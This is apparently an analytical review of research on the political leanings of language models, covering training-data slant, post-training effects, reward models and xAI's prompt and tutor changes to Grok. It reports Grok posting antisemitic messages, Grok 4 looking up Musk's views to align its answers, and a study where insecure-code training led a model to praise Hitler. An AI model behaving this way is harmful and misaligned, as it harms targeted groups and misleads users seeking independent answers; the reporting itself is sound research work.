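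The average score was 0.23 across the 41 models that gave enough valid answers. Twelve scored below zero, on the Republican side, but none scored below −0.4. This is weaker convergence than Rozado's tests suggest. Google's models alone covered most of the range, from 0.80 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to −0.39 for the downloadable Gemma 2 27B.

Peng and colleagues found that the developer's region, the release date and whether the weights were public did not significantly predict whether a model was left, centre-left or centre-right. Size was not a significant predictor either, though they could check it only for the open models. These null results are fairly weak evidence of no effect, because 41 models in three categories are too few to detect a moderate one. The models also gave valid answers only 66% of the time on average (76% for open models and 45% for closed ones), so the comparison between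 open and closed models is partly based on answers to different questions.

Other studies disagree about whether openness and size matter. Sakhawat and colleagues found closed models markedly more culturally progressive than open ones, whereas Barmettler found no difference on Swiss policy (p = 0.870). The German study *Large Means Left* concluded that larger models lean further left. Both factors may matter, but neither seems to have an effect strong enough to appear on every test.

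Peng and colleagues found regional differences on topics that divide the American parties less, such as foreign policy and discrimination. They grouped 34 models by how much concern or knowledge their answers expressed. Models from China and the Middle East were less likely than American ones to fall into the groups that expressed more concern or knowledge. However, one regression coefficient behind this result is −71.88, which implies odds of practically zero. A value like that usually means one region had no models in a category, in which case the reported p-value is unreliable.

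### The claim that models reflect their makers

Buyl and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from models' descriptions of political figures, without asking the models for their opinions. To test a model on Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance, they wrote "Tell me about Edward Snowden" and saved the reply. In a new conversation, they showed the same model the reply, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its own description as neutral.

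The researchers repeated this for every figure and model, in each language the model supported. They had GPT-4 read each figure's English Wikipedia summary and assign political tags from a list of 61, such as support for or opposition to the European Union. They could then calculate how favourably each model, in each language, described the figures who shared a tag.

A scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for the largest share (54.7%) of the variation in how favourably the models described different figures. Western models were relatively favourable towards figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Models from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were less favourable towards those figures and differed most from the other models. When American models answered in English and Chinese models in Chinese, the American models were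 more favourable mainly towards Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models mainly towards Chinese, Soviet, Russian and North Korean leaders.

The models in that last comparison differ in both their developers and the language they are using. Language alone had an effect, since the same model described people differently when asked in different languages. The regional differences also largely matched the differences between the regions' main languages. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Buyl and colleagues add that YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English, may reflect Russian views more strongly because Russian texts make up more of its training data. That would be an inherited lean, which would not require Yandex to make any decision about politics.

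The results within the United States also fit the paper's title poorly. Gemini and Grok were furthest apart, but the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok more than Gemini. The researchers collected these answers in November and December 2024, using Grok 1.5 and an experimental version of Gemini. In the newspaper's test of June 2026, Grok and OpenAI's model were far apart and Gemini was the most balanced. The results probably differ because both the models and the tests changed, so the 2024 grouping is weak evidence about the companies' current products.

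Several features of the method add noise:

- Each model judged its own descriptions, so a model that writes a flattering portrait but reads it as neutral would get the same score as one that wrote a neutral portrait.
- Nobody systematically checked GPT-4's tags against human judgment.
- The researchers discarded about 14% of the replies because the model refused or its description did not match the person's Wikipedia page.
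- Western figures, especially Americans, are overrepresented among those tested.

The differences may also be small. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", but he is concerned that even small effects could matter when so many people use these models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

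### How both claims can hold

Part of the disagreement comes from the studies' methods. When comparing regions, Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average score for each tag, so a region's result shows only how far it departs from the others. If every model described environmentalists warmly, the subtraction would remove that shared warmth. The analysis can therefore detect differences between regions but cannot show how much the models have in common. Most of the convergence studies can miss differences, because they place models on a left-right scale, and a model can score left of centre however it describes the Hong Kong opposition.

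The subject of the questions probably matters more. Studies that found little or no effect of national origin asked about Western domestic policy. A Chinese developer has little stake in that, so its model is likely to keep whatever lean it inherited. But the developer and its government both have a stake in how the model answers questions about Chinese dissidents. Differences between developers should therefore be largest on geopolitics and on the developer's own government. Buyl and colleagues found Chinese and American models furthest apart on these subjects. This pattern also fits Bladon and Bent's finding that most model families shifted towards their developers' home countries during post-training.

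Attitudes to governments may need their own scale. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's leaning towards democracy or authoritarianism as a separate dimension of political bias. Two models that agree on taxes and health care could still differ on this dimension, and a left–right quiz would give them the same score.

This explanation combines studies that tested different models at different times. The DeepSeek model that described political figures in 2024 was V2.5, while the one that resembled OpenAI's on American policy in 2026 was V4 Pro. A direct test would ask the same models about governments and domestic policy in the same language, then check whether Chinese and American models differ more on governments. If they differed as much on domestic policy, the explanation would be wrong.

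xAI's Grok is an exception to the agreement on domestic policy. Fratzscher (2026), in *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen* ("Most AIs give sound and balanced policy recommendations"), asked five chatbots which parties would govern best in Germany and in the state of Saxony-Anhalt. Four gave broadly similar assessments. SuperGrok, the paid version of Grok, rated the right-wing populist AfD as the most effective future government on almost half of the economic and social indicators, relying mostly on the party's own material. Grok's 10 right-only answers in the Washington Post's test also concerned questions on which the other models mostly leaned left or gave both sides. Models may therefore give similar answers wherever their developers have no particular reason to intervene, whether the topic is domestic or foreign. xAI, unlike most of its competitors, has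 publicly objected to the usual answers on domestic politics.

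## The political content of training data

Most chatbots lean the same way on American politics, possibly because they share training data. The developers of the leading chatbots do not publish their data, so researchers study open models, whose developers release both the weights and the training text.

### Counting left- and right-leaning documents

Ceron and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They chose three models whose training data does not overlap: the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, and Pythia, an older research model from the nonprofit EleutherAI. If the models had shared data, an odd feature of one dataset could have made all three lean the same way. Only Olmo 3 also came with usable post-training data.

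The researchers took between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, mostly by random sampling, and left out code and mathematics. Two AI models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The researchers instructed the models to consider partisan vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), policy positions, and which aspects of an issue the document emphasised or omitted. Most neutral documents had nothing to do with politics.

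| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main part of pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, final part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Fine-tuning set | Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
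| Preference set | Olmo 3, pairs of better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, political documents made up about 5.4% of the pretraining samples and 2.5% of the post-training sets, but those in the post-training sets were much more lopsided. Left-leaning documents were rarer in Olmo's fine-tuning set than in its web text. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents still rose, because the right-leaning share fell more sharply, from 2.17% to 0.36%. The imbalance was even greater for the previous version, Olmo 2, whose fine-tuning set had nearly 12 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

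The classifier's mistakes probably understate the imbalance. In a test on news articles labelled by people, it identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On documents from Olmo's own data, it identified 81% and 89%. It also marked 14% of neutral news articles as slanted. That error rate must be far lower on ordinary web pages, since only 5.4% of them received either label, but there are so many neutral pages that some of the documents labelled political are probably neutral.

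Ceron and colleagues also checked documents' sources against 94 of the most visited American news sites. Human annotators had judged more articles left-leaning than right-leaning on 74 of these sites, and the reverse on the other 20. The 74 left-leaning sites supplied about 85% of the matching documents in Dolma 3. Ceron and colleagues present this check as independent of the classifier, but they counted only documents the classifier had already marked as slanted.

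### From documents to stances

A left-leaning document might be about abortion or about farm subsidies, so overall counts can't show whether a model's views match its data. For that, the researchers had another AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, label documents as supporting or opposing eight broad policies, such as stronger environmental protection and tighter limits on migration. They summarised each dataset's stance on a policy as:

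score = (S − O) / (S + O)

The score is (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives (839 − 217) / (839 + 217) = 0.59. On restricting migration, 234 documents were in support and 280 opposed, for a score of −0.09, so the web text was almost evenly divided. The score does not reflect how many documents it is based on. Olmo 2's fine-tuning set scored −0.67 on restricting migration, but from only 104 documents.

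To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting advice questionnaires in seven European countries. One proposed free childcare for all parents for at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counted as support for a larger welfare state. The researchers wrote each statement in six versions, including a negated one, paired each version with 12 instructions, and ran each combination 30 times. This produced 2,160 answers per statement, enough to detect a weak tendency in a base model that often gives unusable or contradictory answers.

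On each of the eight policies, every dataset leaned the same way. The documents mostly favoured environmental protection, social welfare, international cooperation and minority rights, and mostly opposed free-market economics, spending restraint, limits on migration and, more weakly, tough law-and-order policies. The models generally did the same. Across seven pairings of a model version with a dataset, the correlation between the model's stances and the dataset's averaged 0.88. It was already about 0.91 for Olmo's base model and rose to 0.96 after training on example answers. For Pythia it was only 0.66, which is not statistically significant with eight policies.

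### How much the correlation shows

The correlation shows that data and models lean in the same direction, but it provides little evidence that models follow their data policy by policy. Support is the left-wing position on four of the eight policies and the right-wing position on the other four. A dataset and a model that both lean left overall will therefore tend to have positive scores on the same four policies and negative scores on the rest, which is enough to produce a high correlation. Based on the paper's document counts, a hypothetical model that took the left-wing position with equal strength on every policy would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly higher than the 0.88 for Falcon, which was trained on RefinedWeb.

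The pretraining datasets are also too similar to tell apart. The stances of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so Falcon's answers must match the Pile, which it never trained on, about as well as they match RefinedWeb. Using datasets with no documents in common rules out an oddity of one collection as the explanation, but not some other cause that affects all three models. Five of the seven pairings come from Olmo, the only family with data for every stage, and all the documents are in English. That leaves out Chinese state media, for example, which other researchers have found in an open dataset.

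Pretraining the same model on two mixes of text that differ only in their political balance could settle whether that balance affects the political leaning of the model's answers. Ceron and colleagues leave this experiment to future work.

Even without such an experiment, data from the two training stages indicate that post-training probably strengthens the lean, although its direction may already exist after pretraining. In Olmo's case, the ratio in the fine-tuning set is about three and a half times that in the main pretraining data, and the stances in the fine-tuning set are significantly stronger on five of the eight policies. If the lean came entirely from the web, there would be no reason for post-training data to be more skewed than web text.

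### Base models against instruction-tuned models

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version, the same model after post-training, is a more direct way to find out what each stage contributes. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Only a Little to the Left* with older models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, using statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. Base models scored near zero overall, and the instruction-tuned versions leaned left. However, the base scores were unstable, and an average near zero can hide many contradictory answers. The smaller Llama 2 base model looked moderately left-wing when asked to "give your opinion" on a statement and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond" to it.

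Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, reached the stronger conclusion that post-training, and not mainly the pretraining data, produces the partisan lean. They gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B policy questions from a large survey of American voters, and placed the answers on the same scale as the voters'. On the 2022 questions, the instruction-tuned models scored around −2.75, close to the average for self-described strong Democrats (−3.06). Post-training had moved Qwen to the left by 3.4 points and Falcon by 2.9. Llama moved only 1.0 point, because its base model was already between weak and strong Democrats.

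They also found that the base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers across the questions, while the instruction-tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. Post-training may therefore turn a loose collection of positions into something like an ideology.

Rozado suggested that such gaps may partly be an artefact of base models' incoherent answers, since random answers pull a score towards the centre whatever the model's underlying tendency. Aldahoul and colleagues tested for one version of this problem by reversing the order of the options. They dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose the first option. The other three models' most common answers were the same in both orders more than 85% of the time. Purely random answers are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though a base model can answer consistently without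 treating the question as a request for a political view.

These results conflict less with those of Ceron and colleagues than the papers' conclusions suggest. Ceron and colleagues found a weak leftward signal in most base models, and Aldahoul and colleagues found one base model clearly to the left and others near the centre. Pretraining may give models a mild, inconsistent lean that post-training strengthens, which would explain both findings. This is a guess, because the two teams used different models and questions. If it is right, rewriting the training corpus, as xAI plans to do, would not remove an important source of the lean unless the company also changed its post-training data.

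Post-training can make models more neutral, too. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, compared base and instruction-tuned models by showing them politicians' posts on X. The models had to say whether they supported or opposed the position in a post, were neutral, or were not sure. In all three families, the instruction-tuned version gave neutral answers more often:

| Model | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, instruction-tuned |
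|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

This is compatible with a shift to the left, because an instruction-tuned model may decline to take sides more often and still lean further left when it has to choose. Aldahoul and colleagues asked for a one-word "support" or "oppose", whereas Osman and colleagues also allowed a neutral answer. Osman and colleagues suggest that developers are encouraging neutrality. Another possible explanation, at least for Llama, is that the base model, which never answers "neutral", handles the multiple-choice format poorly.

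### Other explanations for the common lean

The data may skew left because the people and organisations who publish political text in English are not a cross-section of voters. Of the 94 news outlets, 74 lean left, which fits this explanation. But at most about a fifth of the political documents in Dolma 3 came from those outlets, and the study does not identify who wrote the rest. A model's training data could also contain more left-leaning text partly because people on the left write more about certain subjects. In several of the datasets, left-leaning documents dealt more often with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones with taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

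Developers also filter web pages for quality. This might favour the left by selecting professional and academic writing over forums and small blogs, but the evidence is mixed. RefinedWeb and the Pile, which Ceron and colleagues describe as the least curated of their pretraining datasets, have higher left-to-right ratios than the more heavily filtered Olmo 3 data. Within Olmo 3, the ratio fell from 1.77 in the broad web collection to 1.66 in the filtered text used in the final part of pretraining, while within Olmo 2 it rose from about 2.8 to 3.1. Filters therefore don't seem to have a large effect in a consistent direction, although comparing the same pages before and after filtering would be a better test.

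The views of human raters are a common explanation for the part of the lean that comes from post-training. Rozado suggests that raters may follow prevailing cultural norms, or choose the answers they think their employers want. On a related problem, *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) proposes that post-training teaches models to give socially desirable answers when a question names a sensitive attribute. It cites a study in which models showed little prejudice when the text mentioned race, but considerable prejudice when the only clue was African American English. If political answers work the same way, an openly political questionnaire could produce a stronger lean than a less obviously political task.

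Tests of reward models give some support to the rater explanation. These models learn to predict which answers raters prefer, then score a chatbot's answers during training. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements about the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

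A reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, so it may already have a political lean before it is trained on human ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) showed this for values in general. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma rated variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama rated variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. The pretrained models differed in the same way, and the difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. Love and freedom are not party positions, but the result means that a left-leaning reward model does not prove that its raters leaned left.

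Raters also had little direct involvement in the skewed data that Ceron and colleagues measured. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo's developers replaced older answers in the fine-tuning set with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For many of the preference pairs, they treated an answer from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, without anyone comparing the two. An OpenAI model judged many of the other pairs. Human opinions could have influenced the data only indirectly, through the ratings that OpenAI and Alibaba had used for their own models.

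This suggests another explanation, that models acquire the lean from one another. The clearest example comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who found that the stances models picked up from WildChat and Alpaca matched the answers in those datasets. WildChat contains answers from GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of the political answers they sampled from it were neutral. In Alpaca, 67% supported whatever the question was about. Olmo's developers evidently regard such transfer as a risk, since they removed reasoning text that reflected "Chinese political values" when they used the outputs of Chinese models. They list no filter for American partisanship. Copying could explain why developers with different aims end up with similar chatbots, but not why the models they copied leaned left.

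Some answers may count as left-leaning only because they are accurate. If Democrats are more likely than Republicans to accept a scientific finding, a model that reports the finding correctly will look Democratic. Fulay and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training reward models on material such as school science questions and basic facts, solely to prefer true statements to false ones. They removed the few examples with political content, but the models still preferred the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases.

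That result does not show that accuracy causes the lean. The researchers built these reward models on Pythia, whose pretraining data contains 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, so the preference may already have been present in Pythia. The pattern across topics also fits the accuracy explanation poorly. The preference for left-leaning statements was more than three times as strong on labour unions as on climate change, where scientific evidence is much more relevant. On taxation and the death penalty, the models preferred the right-leaning statements. Accuracy is a plausible explanation for some answers about climate or vaccines, but not for arguments against the death penalty, which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both made in the Washington Post's test.

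*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues more broadly that the lean follows from the aims of alignment, the training meant to make models behave well. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a counterexample to the strongest form of this claim. Google trains it to be safe and helpful, much as competitors train their models, yet the model presented both sides in nearly all of its answers to the newspaper's questions.

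## How xAI tried to change Grok's politics

xAI has tried more openly than any other large American developer to move its model away from the common lean. It has given its raters political instructions, edited Grok's system prompt many times, and announced a plan to rewrite the pretraining data. Because web text leans the other way, Grok is a good case for seeing whether the developer's aim or the data prevails.

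Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, has repeatedly accused other AI companies of letting "woke" political correctness corrupt their models. He said xAI would have "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not", according to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*. When he announced Grok that November, he called it "based", a term of praise on the online right for someone who voices unfashionable opinions. He joked that he had "no idea who could have guided it this way", Fortune (2023) reported. xAI's official goal is therefore a truthful and neutral chatbot, not a conservative one.

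Early tests put Grok on the left. In December 2023 Rozado gave it the Political Compass quiz, and its result was similar to ChatGPT's. Musk replied that the chart exaggerated the problem but that xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral", according to DT Next's *Musk to make 'Grok' more politically neutral*. The Decoder reported that Grok was also left of centre in Rozado's larger study of 24 models. When Rozado later averaged the results of four quizzes, Grok 3, released in February 2025, was closer to the centre than its rivals. Ordinary readers may not have noticed much difference, since the Americans who rated chatbots' answers in 2025 perceived xAI's models as the second most left-slanted.

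Musk blames the training data. In February 2025 he wrote that a "woke mind virus" was hard to remove even from Grok because "there is so much woke content on the internet", according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. But most of the changes that outsiders can document came from later stages of development, which are easier to alter.

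### What xAI told its tutors

In February 2025, Business Insider described internal xAI documents that told the company's "AI tutors" to look for "woke ideology". The documents also said that Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" and, according to CBS News, that it should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. That last rule is reasonable for settled facts, but on disputed questions it leaves the tutor to decide whether there is a second side worth presenting.

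Built In also reports that xAI instructed reviewers to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. If the guidelines named no equivalent conservative topics, they could make Grok lean right even if every correction was accurate. For example, if a model makes as many errors favoring the left as the right, and reviewers look only for those favoring the left, the remaining errors will make the model lean right.

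At least one xAI worker thought this was the purpose. Dave Lee of Bloomberg Opinion quotes the worker telling Business Insider, "The general idea seems to be that we're training the MAGA version of ChatGPT". This is one person's impression, and nobody outside xAI has compared the same model before and after the tutors' work. Grok 3's more central quiz scores are consistent with the guidelines having some effect, but xAI had also trained a new base model by then.

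xAI later replaced many of these people. On the evening of 12 September 2025 it emailed at least 500 members of its data annotation team, the largest team in the company, to say that it was cutting back on general tutors. Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* reports that they would receive their salaries until their contracts ended on 30 November. The team had gained about 700 people since February. The next day xAI announced that it would expand its specialist tutors tenfold, hiring in fields such as science, finance, medicine and safety, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*.

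xAI gave no political reason for the layoffs, and a company that wants better answers on medicine has an obvious reason to hire doctors. They are still a problem for anyone comparing Grok's answers from early 2025 with its answers from 2026, because the people rating those answers changed in between.

### The system prompt from February to July 2025

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said a former OpenAI employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking, VentureBeat reported. A former xAI engineer publicly asked whether staff could edit the prompt without review. xAI removed the instruction. When Fortune (2025) asked Grok the users' questions, Grok answered that Musk does amplify disinformation, so the instruction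 evidently had no lasting effect.

Babuschkin also said that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do, according to a post by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Outsiders know about the February line only because of this openness. Many other companies could add a similar instruction without anyone noticing.

The next incident came in May. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how, for several hours on a Wednesday, Grok answered questions about unrelated subjects on X, Musk's social network, with replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory that white South Africans are being systematically exterminated. xAI said an employee had changed the prompt without authorisation. Because the system prompt comes before every conversation, an instruction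 meant for one topic can affect answers about any other.

After this episode xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The collection is less useful now than it was in 2025. xAI's page listed 18 November 2025 as the date of the collection's last update, although the company was still updating other projects in September 2026. The published prompts were probably out of date by then, given how many new models xAI had released.

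In June 2025, after Grok used information from Media Matters, a progressive media watchdog that Musk was suing, Musk wrote to Grok, "Your sourcing is terrible." Musk Watch reports that he promised an update that week. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

The published prompt changed that weekend. The May version had warned Grok against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the new prompt told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The new prompt also told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

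Soon afterwards a user asked Grok whether electing more Democrats would be bad. Grok said it would be "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The blogger thezvi reports in *No, Grok, No* that when asked the same question about Republicans, Grok replied that electing more of them "isn't inherently bad", again citing Heritage. The two answers together are better evidence of a political lean than either alone, but both came from one public thread, and thezvi notes that Grok may simply have relied on a partisan source. If so, the lean came from the search results as much as from the prompt.

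### The antisemitic posts and xAI's explanation

On 8 July Grok began posting antisemitic messages on X. When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with Jewish people, Grok named Adolf Hitler, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were often behind "anti-white" activism.

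Many reports connected these posts with the "politically incorrect" line, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, did. xAI gave a different account. It said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had reactivated old code, which affected Grok for 16 hours. xAI then ran what engineers call ablations, which means removing parts of a system and checking whether the fault disappears. It blamed three instructions:

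- One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The last told it to "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

On this account, Grok copied the tone of whatever thread it was in, and extremist users set that tone. Musk's first explanation was similar: he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", CBS News reported.

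The three instructions that xAI held responsible don't include the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt. One of them, about offending politically correct people, resembles it, but Willison points out that those words never appeared in the prompts xAI had published. Anyone trying to work out the cause from the public record would therefore have been missing one of the instructions.

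In thezvi's view, adding the published line to the prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have had the same effect, so xAI had probably also been retraining Grok. The American Prospect (2025) suggested how retraining could go wrong. Researchers had trained a model to write insecure code, and it then began praising Hitler and telling users to kill themselves. Training for one bad behaviour had apparently strengthened others that the model associated with it. An attempt to make Grok less "woke" might have had a similar side effect.

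thezvi's own post contains some evidence against the retraining theory. By all reports at the time, only the public bot on X produced such messages, while the private version of Grok behaved normally. If both ran on the same weights, retraining alone can't explain the difference, whereas a separate prompt and the surrounding threads can. Outsiders can't confirm that the weights were the same, and xAI did not release the results of its ablations. Its explanation still fits the known facts better than the alternatives.

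On 12 July Musk wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a left-wing Grok and "mechahitler". He added that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative).

### Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 in the same week, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. Asked which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and told to answer in one word, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok looked for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

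The published prompt did not mention Musk and told Grok to look for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI made it and that Musk owned xAI, so it treated his opinions as a guide when someone asked for its own. Changing "who do you support" to "who should one support" backed this up, because Grok then ignored the one-word limit and produced a long comparison of both sides.

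xAI confirmed most of this on 15 July. It said that Grok reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. This is an awkward case for the distinction between inherited lean and developer intent. xAI had not asked for the behaviour, at least in the prompt, but the behaviour would have made Grok's answers match its owner's views anyway. A study that found such a match could easily have mistaken it for a deliberate policy.

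xAI corrected the problem with another prompt line. Answers now had to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". A second post by Willison (2025) quotes a related instruction for questions about Grok's identity or preferences, on which "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted".

### The plan to rewrite the training data

In June 2025 Musk proposed a much more ambitious change. According to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025), xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", then retrain Grok on the result. Musk also asked X users for "divisive facts" that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Axios found Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories among the suggestions.

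It is unclear how much of this xAI has carried out. In July Musk said that its next foundation model, V7, should be much better, but xAI has disclosed almost nothing about its training data. The *xAI Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models in December 2025, gave the company a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires that data. No one has shown that xAI used the "divisive facts" either.

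The plan is also circular. The model that rewrites the corpus was trained on the old one, so it may keep the lean that Musk wants to remove. xAI could counter this by giving the rewriting model political instructions, but any bias in those instructions would enter the new model's weights.

If xAI carried out the plan, the effect should appear in Grok even without a system prompt. A researcher would have to ask the old and new models the same questions without a system prompt to detect it, but changes in the tutors or their guidelines could also explain any difference.

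### The New York Times test

The best evidence of how the prompt changes affected Grok comes from a test that the New York Times published in September 2025. Reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a polling organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times, to recreate older versions of the chatbot, and examined thousands of answers in all.

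The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* gives several examples:

| Prompt version | Change by xAI | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Starting point for the comparison | Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | Permission to be "politically incorrect" | The left "has been associated with more violent incidents" |
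| 8 July | Temporary withdrawal of that permission | The number of genders is "potentially infinite" |
| 11 July | Instructions to be more independent and not to trust mainstream media blindly | There are two genders, and the earlier view is "subjective fluff" |

By 11 July more than half the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, most of them on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData. Heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that an update just after the antisemitic posts interrupted the rightward trend, shifting the answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed that shift within days.

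Every version in this within-model experiment had the same pretraining and the same tutors' ratings, so the prompt is the main explanation for any difference between them. Comparing old screenshots would instead mix changes in the prompt with changes in the weights and the search tool. The prompt explanation is more convincing because the answers moved right, then left, then right again as xAI changed the instructions, which would be an odd coincidence if the instructions had no effect.

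The test also has weaknesses. xAI's published record was incomplete, so the recreated versions may lack lines that the real Grok had, such as the one Willison looked for and didn't find. Questions sent through an API also lack the thread that surrounds a question on X, and in its account of 8 July, xAI put much of the blame on that thread. The Times therefore measured the effect of the known prompts on isolated questions, which could be larger or smaller than the change users saw.

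The overall shift is also less certain than the headline suggests. Answers to more than half of the 41 questions (at least 21) moved right, and answers to a third (about 14) moved left. If the split was exactly 21 to 14, 35 coin flips would come out at least that uneven about three times in ten. Asking each question many times reliably shows how Grok's answer to it changed, but not whether answers to a different 41 questions would have moved in the same proportions. The contrast between economic and social issues is more informative than the total.

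xAI sells businesses a version of Grok, called "Unprompted Grok" by the Times, that runs without the editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that deliberate editorial choices caused the public Grok's slant. Those choices do seem to explain the difference between the two versions.

If Grok without its prompt resembled its rivals, then the tutors' guidelines about "woke ideology" had not yet made the underlying model clearly more conservative than theirs. "Neutral" is also a relative term here, because Americans judged most answers from OpenAI's models to be left-leaning. Without its prompt, Grok may have leaned left like its rivals, and the prompt may then have moved its answers to the right. This comparison dates from the summer of 2025, and Grok's 2026 scores come from newer models.

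### Why the prompt moved topics in different directions

A simple explanation is that the prompt pushed answers on every topic to the right, but some moved less than others. If an instruction added 1 to the log-odds of a conservative answer on every topic, the share of conservative answers would rise from 50% to 73% on a topic where the model was evenly split. On a topic where the share started at 5%, it would rise to about 13%, which a reader might not notice. This could explain why answers on social topics moved less, but it doesn't explain why they moved left.

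Libertarianism would explain more of Grok's answers. xAI told Grok to think independently and distrust established authorities, but never told it to be conservative. Someone who distrusts authority may want less government involvement in both the economy, a right-wing position in the United States, and abortion, a left-wing one. Libertarianism fits Grok's answers on discrimination less well, because many libertarians oppose anti-discrimination rules for private businesses. Questions on drug laws and state surveillance, where libertarians and conservatives often disagree, would help test this explanation.

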